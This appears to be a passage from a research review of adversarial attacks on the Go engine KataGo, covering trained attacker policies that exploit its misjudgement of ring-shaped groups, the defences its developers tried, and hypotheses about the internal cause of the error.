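Three amateur players checked 100 examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. Given the original best move as a hint, they recognised all the network's wrong moves as mistakes, but only 70% of the wrong moves chosen with search.

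Some of the failures come from the input format. KataGo's network also receives the most recent moves, so the extra stones look like moves the players just chose. When the researchers averaged its move probabilities over two orderings of the history, the success rate of the one-stone attack on its moves fell from 84% to 58%. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, similarly object that the altered history implies KataGo itself chose a poor move. They looked instead for errors that an opponent could cause by playing a normal game.

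### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an AlphaZero-style attacker network by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. The attacker learned only from its own turns, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights or use its gradients. They started with an early version of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

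The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early under the computer scoring rules. This attack exploited KataGo's choice of move more than any misjudged shape. The researchers blocked the trick and trained a second attacker, which exploited a different mistake. The attacker builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring, and the attacker then surrounds and captures the ring.

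| KataGo's rounds per move | Ring attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search), passing trick blocked | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096, passing trick blocked | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific fault in KataGo. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the attacker's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

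KataGo's predicted chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a lost game, then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. The project page *Adversarial policies in Go* describes games where the predicted chance stayed high many moves after KataGo's position was beyond saving. Even with 4,096 rounds of search, KataGo's predictions in lost games were much worse than in self-play until about 40 to 50 moves from the end. Comparing the static score with a search this long would therefore have missed many of these errors.

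### How much extra search helps

To separate the effect of search from the attacker's skill, a Go expert picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 rounds of search. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win that game. The researchers then gave KataGo more time to search.

| Rounds | Winning move | Unclear move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
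| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

These games came from an earlier version of the attacker, and later games were harder. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million rounds, it still chose a losing move after a billion rounds.

The final attacker also set deeper traps for opponents that searched more. The decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture in games against KataGo with 10 million rounds of search, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games with 1,600 rounds. A search long enough to catch some errors may therefore be too short to catch others.

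### Defences and later attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring attack in progress. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it beat the new network too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The second defence alternated nine rounds of defence and attack, and the third replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board in a single layer.

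| Defence | New attack | Defender's rounds | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of defence and attack | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
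| Same network | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Same network | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's summary of the research. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions.

Each defence worked against the attacks the network had trained on, but new variants still beat it. Human players see the variants as nearly the same and can stop them equally easily. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks do not represent the ring shape in a general way. The defences made attacks take more compute, and the separately trained attacker rarely won when the network searched for longer.

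Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer blocks in one network. In tests on 24 games supplied by Wang's team, the attack's chance of success fell from 70.4% to 23.9%. The result is promising, but they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and the other defences also looked good against old attacks.

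The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. Its developers have had over two years since then to add training positions, so the table doesn't show how easily an attacker could beat a current version.

### Did the earlier methods reveal the fault?

Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before, although many players had used KataGo since 2019. They found the ring attack through games that KataGo lost, without first seeing signs of it in a picture or probe. Similarly, the backgammon networks' habit of stacking men showed up as bad moves before Tesauro and Sejnowski traced it to a weight. In the video games, by contrast, researchers first saw signs of faults in generated images and then confirmed them in play.

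To build a probe, someone would have had to think of rings as a concept and collect examples. In the online discussion *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's author, David Wu, estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary games would probably include fewer than ten with such a ring. Most feature pictures would also miss these rings because they are so rare.

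### What goes wrong inside the network

Wu attributes the error to the network counting some of a group's liberties (the empty points next to it) more than once. Since convolutions pass information only between neighbors, a simple way to count liberties is for each stone to add its own to the total from one neighbor and pass the sum to the next. This works on a line of stones, where the count stops at the end, but in a ring the count can go round again. If every layer passed it on, 80 layers could carry it four times around a ring of 20 stones, and the group would seem to have far more liberties than it does.

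The best evidence for this comes from editing positions. Wu reports that the error consistently disappears when he breaks the ring, even if the group inside remains surrounded. This suggests that the ring causes the error, but doesn't show that the network is counting liberties. Wu was over 70% confident in the general account. A commenter in another discussion, *Natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard*, calls a similar account a hypothesis without explicit evidence.

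The transformer's failure weakens the part of the explanation based on convolution. Rings are rare in self-play, which could affect both designs. Wu saw large changes in KataGo's predictions within two months of adding ring positions to its training, which supports this second explanation.

Wang and colleagues searched KataGo's activations for the source of the error. They compared a ring position with one in which changing a single stone broke the ring. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. The error may arise in these channels, or they may only pass on an estimate of the group's safety computed in earlier layers.

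There still seems to be no full explanation. Participants in the discussion with Wu mention an attempt to study liberty counting that "didn't get very far". A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggests the ring attack as a problem for future work.

Researchers could next adapt the method used there for ladders, copying the layer-26 channels from the position with the broken ring into the one with the intact ring to see whether KataGo's value becomes more accurate. Equally large changes to other channels would serve as a control. To test the counting theory, they could fill one liberty of a ring and one liberty of a similar group that has a gap. If the network counts the ring's liberties repeatedly, its internal estimate should fall more for the ring.
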